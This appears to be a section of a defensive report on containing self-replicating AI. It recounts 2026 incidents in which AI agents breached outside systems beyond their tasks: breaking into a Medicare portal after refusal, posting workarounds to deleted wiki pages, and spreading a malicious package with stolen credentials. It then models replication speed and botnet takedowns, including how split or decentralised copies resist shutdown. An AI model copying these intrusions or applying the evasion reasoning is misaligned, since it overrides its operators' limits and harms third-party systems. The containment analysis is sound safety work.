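A decoy without a GPU can still attract copies that query a model hosted elsewhere. If the decoy fakes a GPU, the replicator will discover this when inference fails to start, but by then it may have left behind its harness and prompt, which would help investigators recognise the other copies.

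In 2026, a German wiki for software developers became something like an accidental decoy. DSEwiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The strange activity was easy to notice on such a quiet site. Fortune (2026) reports that moderators began deleting the pages in June and that one agent then posted a workaround for the others to find. The public learned whose agents they were only months later, on 4 September, when outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction of the deleted pages.

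### Detection lags in 2026

The wiki was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on outside systems. The agents were carrying out tests or research tasks for their developers, and none of the cases involved weights spreading. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its incidents. The cases are still the best available evidence on detection lag, the time between an event and its discovery by someone able to act.

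| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | Recorded inside OpenAI by 12 August | Government told 10 September, public told 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Weekend of 11–12 July | By Hugging Face within days, by OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–24 July | First victims told 27 July, public told 30 July |
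| Three companies (Google) | May | Testing firm told AI developers in late July | Google confirmed it in September |
| DSEwiki (OpenAI) | By June | Moderators were deleting pages in June | Outside researchers on 4 September |

Such dates need some care. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 records of incidents involving AI agents against the most detailed sources they could open. They corrected 76 records, usually for a number, a date or a model's name, and found that two conflicted with their sources. The Medicare breach is dated 18 June in the United States and 19 June in Australia. Hugging Face and Anthropic published their own accounts, while the Google dates come from press reports and the company's statements to journalists.

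The Medicare case had the longest documented chain of delays. An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, got into a government statistics portal after it was refused some of the data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, eight weeks after it happened, but took another four weeks to tell the government.

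OpenAI reported the breach by email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, to an inbox for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that government staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

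Most of the discoveries in the table can be traced to Hugging Face noticing an intruder, though it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It disclosed the incident the day after it found out, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. On 23 July Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the next day it had found all three of its incidents. OpenAI's wider review, also prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, found the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the other breaches might have stayed hidden much longer.

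Evidence of the earliest breaches had been in Anthropic's records since April, and the company took about a day to find it once somebody looked. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. McKerchar credits the company for auditing itself but thinks the timeline "leaves room for improvement".

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, while the Australian government and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The size of the intrusion may explain part of the difference. The Hugging Face attack involved many thousands of actions across several internal clusters, whereas the agent in the Medicare portal read some files, wrote one small test file and set up no lasting access. A copy of a model that stays on a server and uses its chips should be easier to notice than the Medicare intrusion. A busy,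 well-run data centre would therefore probably detect it in less than twelve weeks, though detection could take longer on a neglected machine.

The fastest detection was automated. Claude Mythos 5 used its PyPI account to upload a malicious package, which PyPI's security systems removed after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Removing the package did not revoke the access Claude had already gained.

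Disclosure added further delay even when developers knew what had happened. Irregular, the firm that ran the tests in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies, told the affected AI developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google confirmed the breaches in September, after a newspaper report. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had informed the three companies but saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. As a result, other network owners had no public warning from Google to check their own systems.

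Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute is adding real-time monitoring to its cyber tests that should block agents before they reach outside systems. In November the Australian government accepted a recommendation to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within fixed deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

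Both measures rely on a developer or tester who runs the model and can read its transcripts. Transcript reviews uncovered the Medicare breach and all of Anthropic's incidents. If a replicator ran a published model on hijacked machines, no company would have its transcripts to review, and the first warning would have to come from a victim, a network operator or a decoy.

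## How fast a response has to be

A warning that arrives a week late may make little difference or may come too late to help, depending on how fast the copies multiply. The usual measure of this speed is the doubling time, which is how long the number of running copies takes to double. Computer worms spread much as infectious diseases do, so engineers in the early 2000s used epidemiologists' equations to work out how quickly defenders would have to act. The same equations apply to AI replicators, although nobody has yet measured a doubling time for one on real networks.

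### Growth and removal

If a replicator starts with N0 copies and their number doubles every T hours, the number after t hours is

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings turn one copy into 1,024, and twenty turn it into about a million. The number of doublings during a delay is the length of the delay divided by the doubling time, T. A three-day delay leaves defenders facing twice as many copies if T is three days, but 256 times as many (eight doublings) if T is nine hours.

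The starting number of copies matters much less. An attacker who launches ten copies instead of one gains only 3.3 doublings. Likewise, a single clean-up that removes 90 per cent of the copies sets the replicator back 3.3 doublings. With a three-day doubling time, it recovers in ten days unless the defenders have also changed something else.

Growth slows when the replicator runs out of vulnerable machines. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study of how to contain worms, describe this with the logistic equation

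di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. The contact rate, β, is the number of vulnerable machines that one copy would reach per unit of time if none were infected yet. While i is small, the worm grows exponentially with a doubling time of ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Later, more of its attempts reach machines that are already infected, and growth stops when every vulnerable machine has a copy. If there are K vulnerable machines, a single copy spreads to half of them in about log2(K) doubling times. A worm with the same doubling time therefore takes only 6.6 doubling times longer to infect half of a million machines than half of ten thousand.

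Neither formula includes defenders. Suppose they remove each copy after an average lifetime L. The number of copies then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (β − 1/L) · N

The population shrinks only if defenders remove the average copy before it makes one successor. This means L must be less than 1/β, which is T/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. If the copies would double every three days when left alone, defenders have to remove the average copy within about 4.3 days.

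A response that narrowly misses that limit still slows growth considerably. With an average lifetime of five days, the same replicator would double every 22 days instead of every three. Even if defenders beat the limit by removing the average copy in 2.2 days, the population would halve only every three days, and a thousand copies would take about a month to die out.

The average can also hide a few machines that nobody ever cleans. If one new copy in ten lands on such a machine, those copies alone keep the population doubling at least every 30 days, however quickly defenders remove the rest. A later first discovery makes the clean-up larger, but whether it ever finishes depends on how long removal takes after that, including in the worst cases.

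### Code Red, Slammer and Mirai

The Code Red worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), gives Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes. The logistic equation fits these figures well. Under it, a worm that starts on one machine and initially doubles every 37 minutes infects half of 360,000 machines after 11.4 hours and 90 per cent after a little over 13.

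The Slammer worm spread in January 2003, months after Microsoft had released a patch. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Under logistic growth this would have taken less than three minutes, but the worm's traffic clogged the networks it needed. Many sites began to filter that traffic within an hour. The filter was almost ideal, because few important services used the same channel, but it did nothing to limit the spread because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

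The Slammer worm spread quickly because it fitted into one 404-byte packet and an infected machine could send packets without waiting for replies. A 13.5 GB model file is about 33 million times as large and takes nearly two minutes to send at one gigabit per second. A replicator that carries its own weights therefore can't spread nearly as fast as Slammer. One that copies only its harness could spread faster, but every new copy would add to the load on the machines that run the model.

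Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, scanned the internet for connected devices and tried their default passwords (Volný, 2026). La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of Mirai infections were gone after 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74 per cent when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappeared at a constant rate, the average one lasted about 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without notification.

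By the 1.44 rule, quarantine at that speed would contain a replicator if its doubling time were longer than 3.8 days, while unprompted clean-up would work only if the doubling time were longer than 7.2 days. Both figures are probably optimistic for AI, because a provider has to identify an infected customer before quarantining them.

### The quarantine study

In their quarantine study, Moore and colleagues investigated how quickly any containment system would have to react to a worm like Code Red. They simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses per second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it reached. They counted containment as completely effective if no more than 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines had the worm after 24 hours.

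They required this result in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks, because a worm that happens to find a few victims early gets well ahead of the average. After four hours without containment, the average outbreak had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines, and the 95th-percentile outbreak 80 per cent.

The study compared address blacklisting with content filtering. With blacklisting, every machine on the internet refuses traffic from any machine the system has identified as infected. With content filtering, the system distributes a signature, a pattern that identifies the worm, and everyone blocks traffic that contains it. Blacklisting worked if the system reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering could start as late as two hours into the outbreak and still work, because a single signature stops every copy.

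The 20-minute limit follows from the removal rule. Under these assumptions, an infected machine takes an average of 20 minutes to find its next victim, so 1/β is 20 minutes and the doubling time is about 14 minutes. The real Code Red spread more slowly, with a measured doubling time of 37 minutes, which would have given blacklisting about 53 minutes to work.

A more aggressive worm leaves less time to respond. At 100 attempts per second, holding infection to 10 per cent required blacklisting to take effect within three minutes, or filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to take effect within two minutes.

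All these limits assume that every machine takes part. The study then placed the filters on a map of the internet from July 2001. If 75 per cent of networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day, even with a two-hour reaction time. It infected less than 5 per cent if the 40 largest internet providers filtered everything that crossed their networks. But against a worm that made 100 attempts per second, the 100 largest providers could not keep infection below 18 per cent however quickly they reacted, because the worm could still spread through the 0.3 per cent of routes between networks that they did not cover.

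The internet has changed too much since 2001 for those provider counts to hold, but the result about gaps in coverage still applies, as does the study's caveat that filtering loses its advantage if the worm keeps changing. In the extreme case, each copy needs its own signature. The worm that Guan and colleagues built improvises its attacks, and Air and colleagues found that the method of transfer and the configuration of the new copy varied from run to run. For such replicators, the tighter blacklisting limit is safer to plan for, unless defenders can find something that all copies share.

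### A fast case: 54 minutes

In the Palisade demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B made three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. If every copy made a new one every 54 minutes, there would be 1,024 copies after nine hours and about a million after eighteen. By the 1.44 rule, defenders would have to remove copies within 78 minutes on average. If copies appeared at fixed intervals instead of at random times, the limit would be one interval, or 54 minutes.

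The demonstration was a chain in which each copy attacked one prepared machine, so nine hours at the same pace would have produced ten new copies rather than a thousand. Exponential growth requires older copies to keep finding machines they can compromise too.

Failures lengthen the doubling time less than one might expect. The table assumes that every copy tries once every 54 minutes and can try again after a failure. The success rates come from the Palisade tests, and some are for the larger Qwen model, so the table is only a rough guide to any single system.

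| Success per attempt | Doubling time | Time to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54 minutes | 9 hours |
| 33% | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 19% | 3.6 hours | 36 hours |
| 6% | 10.7 hours | 4.5 days |

Even a replicator that fails 94 per cent of the time would reach a thousand copies within a working week if nobody stopped it and it never ran short of targets.

That last condition is the most doubtful. The researchers planted a weakness in every target and told the agent which machine to attack. On the real internet, a replicator has to search for a machine that is reachable and vulnerable and has a large enough GPU. In the quarantine study's model, the contact rate is proportional to the number of such machines. If there were 3,600 of them instead of 360,000, the number of infections from a worm that tried random addresses at Code Red's assumed speed would take 23 hours to double instead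 of 14 minutes. An AI that could work out where GPU servers are likely to be would do better than random search, but no experiment has measured by how much.

### A slow case: days

Anthropic estimates that set-up takes much longer on household devices, at 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. If set-up were the only delay and always succeeded, these would be the doubling times. Growing from one copy to a thousand would then take 12 to 62 days, and defenders would have 1.7 to 9 days to remove the average copy. A doubling time of three days, which would give defenders 4.3 days, is near the fast end of the Gemma range.

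These figures may overstate the speed, because they leave out the search for a device, the transfer of the weights and every failed attempt. Small models have not completed the whole sequence unaided. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Anthropic describes its spreading test as an upper bound on real-world success because the targets required no login. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) reports that Anthropic also expects such systems to replicate slowly.

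Spreading a model over many devices also makes it easier to disrupt. Each of the 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's test held two layers of Gemma, so losing one box would leave a gap in the model. If boxes stayed infected for 10.4 days on average, as devices infected with Mirai did when customers were not notified, a group of 15 would lose its first box after about 17 hours, but it would need at least 71 hours to set up another copy. The replicator would have to keep spare boxes and repair itself repeatedly, which would take more devices per copy and slow its growth.

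However, the slow case could also understate the danger, because its set-up times assume that the model runs at the speed of cheap hardware. A replicator that had also captured a few GPUs could do its reasoning on them and set up household devices much faster.

A replicating AI could also improve as it spread. Anthropic saw the success rate rise from 45 to 84 per cent when each generation left notes for the next. If attempts took the same time throughout, that improvement would shorten the doubling time by about 40 per cent. The jump in Palisade's success rates between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 suggests that a better model could make a larger difference.

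The worm built by Guan and colleagues falls between these cases. Starting from one machine, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 hosts in seven days, and its lines of descent averaged 5.1 generations. That works out to one doubling every 38 hours, or every 29 hours after a logistic correction for the shrinking number of targets. Defenders would have had roughly two days, on average, to remove each copy. The worm would probably spread more slowly in a real network, with active defenders and fewer flaws.

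### How the controls compare

The 2026 incidents and the proposed rules give some idea of how long different responses take. PyPI removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour. Criminals used one stolen Anthropic key for about three weeks. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, cited by Air and colleagues. In the Code Red outbreak, most machines took 16 days to get the patch, and thousands still lacked it after six weeks. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give its agency 30 days to review a training run. The one-day figure for a court order in the table below is an assumption, and it is optimistic if the judge has to hear technical evidence.

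The table shows how many copies a single copy would become during each delay. The nine-hour column is the fast case slowed tenfold, and the 30-day column is the slow case slowed tenfold. Where the formula gives more than a million copies, the replicator would probably run out of suitable machines before reaching that number.

| Delay | Doubling in 54 minutes | In 9 hours | In 3 days | In 30 days |
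|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated removal, 1 hour | 2 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Court order, 1 day | Over a million | 6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Typical detection, 10 days | Over a million | Over a million | 10 | 1.3 |
| Patch, 16 days | Over a million | Over a million | 40 | 1.4 |
| Stolen key revoked, 3 weeks | Over a million | Over a million | 130 | 1.6 |
| Licence decision, 30 days | Over a million | Over a million | 1,000 | 2 |

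The delays are for different kinds of action, so they can't be compared on speed alone. A licence decision made before training can take a month and still be in time, but no licence decision removes copies that are already running.

A customer check also happens before a new copy can run on the rented machine, so it can slow a replicator's growth. If checks blocked 90 per cent of its attempts to rent machines, and it had no other way to get them, its doubling time would become ten times as long. Much of that slowdown would disappear if it could apply as many times as it liked for free.

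Unlike most responses, closing an account stops a million copies as easily as one, provided they all query a hosted model through that account. A court order can compel a provider to act, but stopping copies on a thousand strangers' machines in several countries may require many orders.

Patching protects uninfected machines but doesn't remove existing copies of a worm, and a worm that improvises its attacks has other ways to spread. Even against worms with fixed attacks, patches often reach machines too late. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that caused worldwide damage in 2017, had been available for months before either appeared.

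### Early warnings and late clean-ups

The ten-day row is too pessimistic in one respect, because it uses the median time to discover a single intrusion. A replicator that spreads to more machines gives more people a chance to notice it. If every copy faces the same constant risk of discovery, independent of the others, defenders can expect to find their first copy when there are about 1 + M/T of them, where M is the median time to discover a single copy and T is the doubling time. With a three-day doubling time, that is four copies, after about six days. In the fast case, it is about 270 copies, after just over seven hours.

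So the first warning could come fairly early even if most victims were slow to notice. It would help only if the person who found the copy recognised it as part of an outbreak and told others. If victims kept finding their copies at the same rate, the average copy would last about 14 days, far beyond the limit in either case. Air and colleagues argue that copies could appear faster than people could deal with them manually. Their argument is more persuasive about the clean-up after the first warning than about the warning itself.

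### What survives a tenfold error

These estimates could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In the fast case, a success rate of about 7 per cent would lengthen the doubling time from 54 minutes to nine hours.

Even with such an error in the fast case, licences and patches couldn't be relied on after an outbreak has begun, because nine hours is still far too short for them. In the slow case, a decision that takes a month comes too late if the doubling time is three days or seven hours, but not if it is 30 days. Automated removal within an hour is fast enough at every doubling time in the table, though only narrowly at 54 minutes. An hour would be too long if copies doubled every five minutes, but a 54 GB model takes more than five minutes to cross a one-gigabit connection.

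The error matters most for ordinary security teams, which take days to find and clean a machine. Defenders would have to remove the average copy within 13 hours if the number of copies doubled every nine hours, within 4.3 days if it doubled every three days, and within 43 days if it doubled every 30. A competent team would probably fail against nine-hour doubling and succeed against 30-day doubling. Current experiments can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because none has measured spread across a network with active defenders.

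Even very slow growth is dangerous if it goes undetected. A fourth incident in Anthropic's security tests, from January 2026, went unnoticed until August, when the company identified a set of transcripts that its earlier search had missed (Anthropic 2026). No copies spread in that case, but a replicator that doubled every 30 days would have grown from one copy to about 130 in those seven months.

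## Shutting down a replicating AI that has spread

Defenders who discover 130 copies, or a million, need a way to disable them all. They would probably start with the methods that police and security companies already use against botnets, which are sets of hijacked machines controlled as a group.

### How a takedown works

The quickest method is to revoke an account or an access key. Without knowing where the copies are, a cloud provider can shut down every machine an account rents, and an AI company can stop answering queries that carry a stolen key.

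Most botnets depend on command servers, which send orders to the infected machines. The machines usually find the server by looking up a domain name. Investigators can seize the server, or take control of the domain name and point it at their own computer, known as a sinkhole. The infected machines then contact the sinkhole, which records their addresses and sends no orders.

Internet providers can null-route a command server, discarding all traffic to its address. They can also quarantine customers with infected devices, as some did against Mirai.

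Courts sometimes allow investigators to delete malware from other people's machines. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, a program that Chinese state-backed hackers used for spying, from about 4,258 American computers. The FBI could do this because PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which investigators could send. A replicator's harness is unlikely to have such a command. Without one, investigators would need another way into each machine, and would have to remove the copy without damaging the owner's files.

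Patching or replacing the device is the most lasting remedy, but it's often impractical. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, security expert Bruce Schneier says that many cheap connected devices can't be fixed, and that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one.

| Method | What it depends on | Effect if every copy can act alone |
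|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts and keys | Copies use a provider's model or machines | Stops only the copies on rented machines |
| Seizing or redirecting command servers | Copies need orders or files from a known address | None |
| Blocking by internet providers | Providers can tell which customers have a copy | Isolates copies one connection at a time |
| Remote clean-up | Investigators have access and legal authority | Removes copies one machine at a time |
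| Patching or recall | The maker or the owner cooperates | Protects machines for good, but slowly |

When copies carry their own weights and need no outside instructions, the only methods left to defenders take more work as the number of copies grows. If each device took one minute of a person's time, cleaning two million devices would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work for one person.

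### Conficker

Conficker, a worm for Windows computers, appeared in 2008. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*, it switched off Windows updates and antivirus protection. The usual remedies therefore could not reach an infected machine. Each day, infected computers calculated a new list of domain names and tried them for instructions, rather than contacting a fixed command server. The worm's author could calculate the same list and needed to register only one name on it to send those instructions.

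Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated domain names, so they could predict the names. Security companies, universities and the organisations that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the names before the worm's author could use them.

In February 2009 the author responded with a new version, Conficker C. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* reports that the new version updated nearly a million computers that had an older one. Conficker C generated 50,000 domain names a day, and the group needed help from 110 operators of top-level domains, the endings such as .org or a country code. *Conficker*, an InternetNews.com article from that spring, reports that one operator, Afilias, had already blocked more than 300,000 names. The blocking had to be almost perfect, because stopping 99.99 per cent of the names would still have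 left the author five usable ones every day.

The new version also let infected computers pass instructions directly to one another, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* by ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system. Blocking domain names does not stop these direct connections.

By November 2009 the group had more than 300 member organisations, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Every month it sent the domain operators a list of names to block in the months ahead, and automated checks confirmed that the operators had blocked each one in time. The lists covered 50,000 names a day, or about 18 million a year. Microsoft had offered a reward of $250,000, but the group never identified the author.

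The US Department of Homeland Security funded a review, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group considered its biggest success to be keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure to be the infected computers that it could not clean. SecurityWeek reported in 2011 that at least four million internet addresses were still trying to connect, more than two years after the worm appeared, and that full clean-up may never have been a realistic goal. (Addresses are only a rough guide to machines, since several computers can share one address and one computer can use several over time.)

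Those leftover infections did limited harm because they depended on commands that the Conficker group had blocked. A replicator that carries its own model would not need commands, so four million leftover copies would still be an active outbreak, and blocking commands, the group's main success, would not stop them.

### Kimwolf

Kimwolf grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru, in October 2025. It infected more than two million Android devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes and smart TVs, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). These boxes typically run a stripped-down version of Android with no security features added by the makers. A home router normally shields such devices from the internet, but Kimwolf reached them through residential proxy networks, which route strangers' traffic through household connections.

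Its operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood targets with traffic. The internet company Cloudflare attributed a November 2025 flood to Aisuru and Kimwolf together. It lasted 35 seconds and reached 31.4 terabits per second, then a record.

On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that the Kimwolf botnet was using to spread. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) says this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several rivals copied its methods and competed for the same devices. On 19 March the US Justice Department announced that investigators had seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure behind Kimwolf, Aisuru and two more botnets, which together had infected over three million devices. Canadian and German authorities acted against the suspected operators, and nearly two dozen companies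 helped.

The Justice Department said it aimed to prevent further infections and to limit or end the botnets' ability to attack. Neither aim required repairing the TV boxes, and other criminals kept exploiting the same kind of hardware for the rest of the year. In July the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a proxy company whose network included about two million devices. Jacobs reports in *The FBI and Google just took down a botnet* that the authorities seized hundreds of domains and Google disabled accounts that controlled the network. Google said this had cut the pool of available devices by millions. According to IBTimes UK's *Is Your Smart TV Secretly Helping Hackers?*, Google also warned that removing one provider would not end the threat, because such companies resell access to one another's botnets.

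In November Google shut down the servers behind XCPE, another botnet, which included more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the boxes' manufacturer had installed the malware. Google banned the manufacturer from making certified Android devices, which should keep new infected boxes off the market but does not remove the malware from existing ones. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains that even if the malware is deleted, it reinstalls itself from a protected part of the box's storage when the box restarts.

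Gavin Reid of HUMAN Security, which worked on the XCPE takedown, told Help Net Security that profit sustains these networks and that group action weakens the incentive to run them. That is a good reason to keep seizing servers even when the devices stay infected, but it applies less well to an AI replicating on hijacked machines, which has no staff to pay and no owner who might give up when the income stops.

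### Amodei's warning and the replies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that he worried a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. He proposed slowing AI development and argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

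Many security specialists doubted Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI agents could take over the internet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Amodei gave few specifics and seemed to be extrapolating from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test with their safety classifiers turned off. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a takeover "far-fetched".

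Others thought a swarm could do enormous damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of agents quickly making "good enough" decisions could cause serious disruption.

The Korea Times described Anthropic's post of 12 October as the first attempt to explain how such a botnet might come about. The post supports the word "persistent" much better than "entire internet". Anthropic estimates that a botnet as large as Kimwolf would have the output of about 40 H100s, which is far too little to overwhelm the internet's defences through volume of reasoning alone. But Kimwolf's devices are so hard to clean that a replicator on them could last a long time. Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so events have not yet tested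 it.

### Is there really no central point?

Anthropic wrote that its imagined replicator would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off". That is true of the design it described, in which every copy runs on captured household devices. In the experiment, however, switching off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the whole outbreak.

Real replicators could fall anywhere between those extremes. Defenders could cut off many of the devices infected by Guan and colleagues' worm by disabling the much smaller number of GPU hosts that answer the devices' queries. Copies that share notes need somewhere to store them, such as the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that a replicator might cover its costs by selling its work on a freelancing site. The site and the payment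 company could then both close its accounts. Each of these services makes the replicator faster or more capable, but also gives defenders something to shut off. A replicator that avoids them all is limited to models that its own hosts can run.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this dependence on models and compute is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". He argued that commercial providers can monitor their models and cut off access, while attackers who use open-weight models still have to pay for compute. He is right about rented machines, but the owner of a hijacked machine pays for the compute, usually without knowing it. The replicator is then limited by the speed of the hardware and the chance that the owner will notice.

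### What losing some devices does to a split model

Losing any one of the 15 TV boxes that share a copy of Gemma would stop that copy. In Bonifacic's article, a commentator named Bailey says a model split this way is "not like a worm or a virus". An ordinary worm keeps running on one machine after defenders remove it from another.

If defenders disable a share f of the devices at random, the chance that a group of 15 stays complete is (1 − f)^15. The table applies this to two million devices, which could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. It also shows how a replicator might limit the damage by keeping every part of the model on two devices, which halves the initial number of copies, or by regrouping the surviving devices into complete sets.

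| Devices disabled | Copies left without spares | Copies left with every part on two boxes | Copies left after perfect regrouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62,000 | 64,000 | 127,000 |
| 10% | 27,000 | 57,000 | 120,000 |
| 20% | 4,700 | 36,000 | 107,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 890 | 67,000 |

If the copies have no spare devices, removing a fifth of the devices stops more than 96 per cent of the copies. A takedown of that size would barely weaken an ordinary botnet, but it could cripple the AI, at least for a while.

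How long the effect lasts depends on regrouping. An incomplete model can't work out its own repair, so either a conventional program on the boxes or a copy that is still complete would have to find replacement boxes and send them the missing parts. The boxes would need some way to locate one another, and defenders could join that exchange with a decoy box and collect the others' addresses. Perfect regrouping is unlikely, but the last column shows why the stopped copies should not be counted as gone, since most of their hardware is still infected.

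The replicator's losses also depend on how it distributes each group across internet providers. Suppose one provider serves 10 per cent of the infected machines and quarantines all of them. The replicator would lose 10 per cent of its copies if it had kept each group within one provider's network, but 79 per cent if it had scattered each group at random.

### Who has the authority to act

A US warrant can cover a domain registered or a server located in the United States. The Kimwolf action needed authorities in three countries, though it targeted only a few command systems with suspected human operators. A replicating AI on a million household devices could be in more than a hundred countries, each with its own law on whether police may alter a bystander's device.

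In July 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people or entities in China over BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million Android devices, most of them in Brazil, the United States, Mexico and Argentina. A federal court in New York ordered the defendants to stop their operations worldwide, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sues 25 Chinese Entities Over BADBOX 2.0 Botnet* (2025). An American court has little means of enforcing such an order against unidentified people in China. With a replicating AI, there might be nobody to sue, and the useful orders would be those addressed to internet providers, domain registries and hosting companies.

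The Conficker group did its work without much legal compulsion. Its review credited the cooperation of ICANN and the domain operators, without which the group could have done little. But only a few organisations were involved, they knew what to block, and they had months. If the number of copies of an AI doubled every three days, it would grow about 25-fold during two weeks of negotiation.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts AI agents by who can govern them. One organisation may control every agent, or several may agree on common rules. In "open environments", agents operate on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. The report lists replicating agent populations as one of the system-level failures to prepare for, and finds that some risks are not the responsibility of any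 existing actor.

No government appears to have published a plan written for this emergency. RAND, an American research organisation, has started on the groundwork with a full report on the subject, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify correctly who or what was behind the attack, because this would shape how other countries responded. In several of the 2026 incidents, that took weeks or months, even when a company had the transcripts.

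A usable plan would have to settle in advance who may order internet providers to disconnect customers, who may change software on private devices, and how to pass the addresses of infected machines to foreign governments. Australian officials found OpenAI's warning almost 36 hours after it arrived, even though that case involved only one agent on one portal.

### Extreme options

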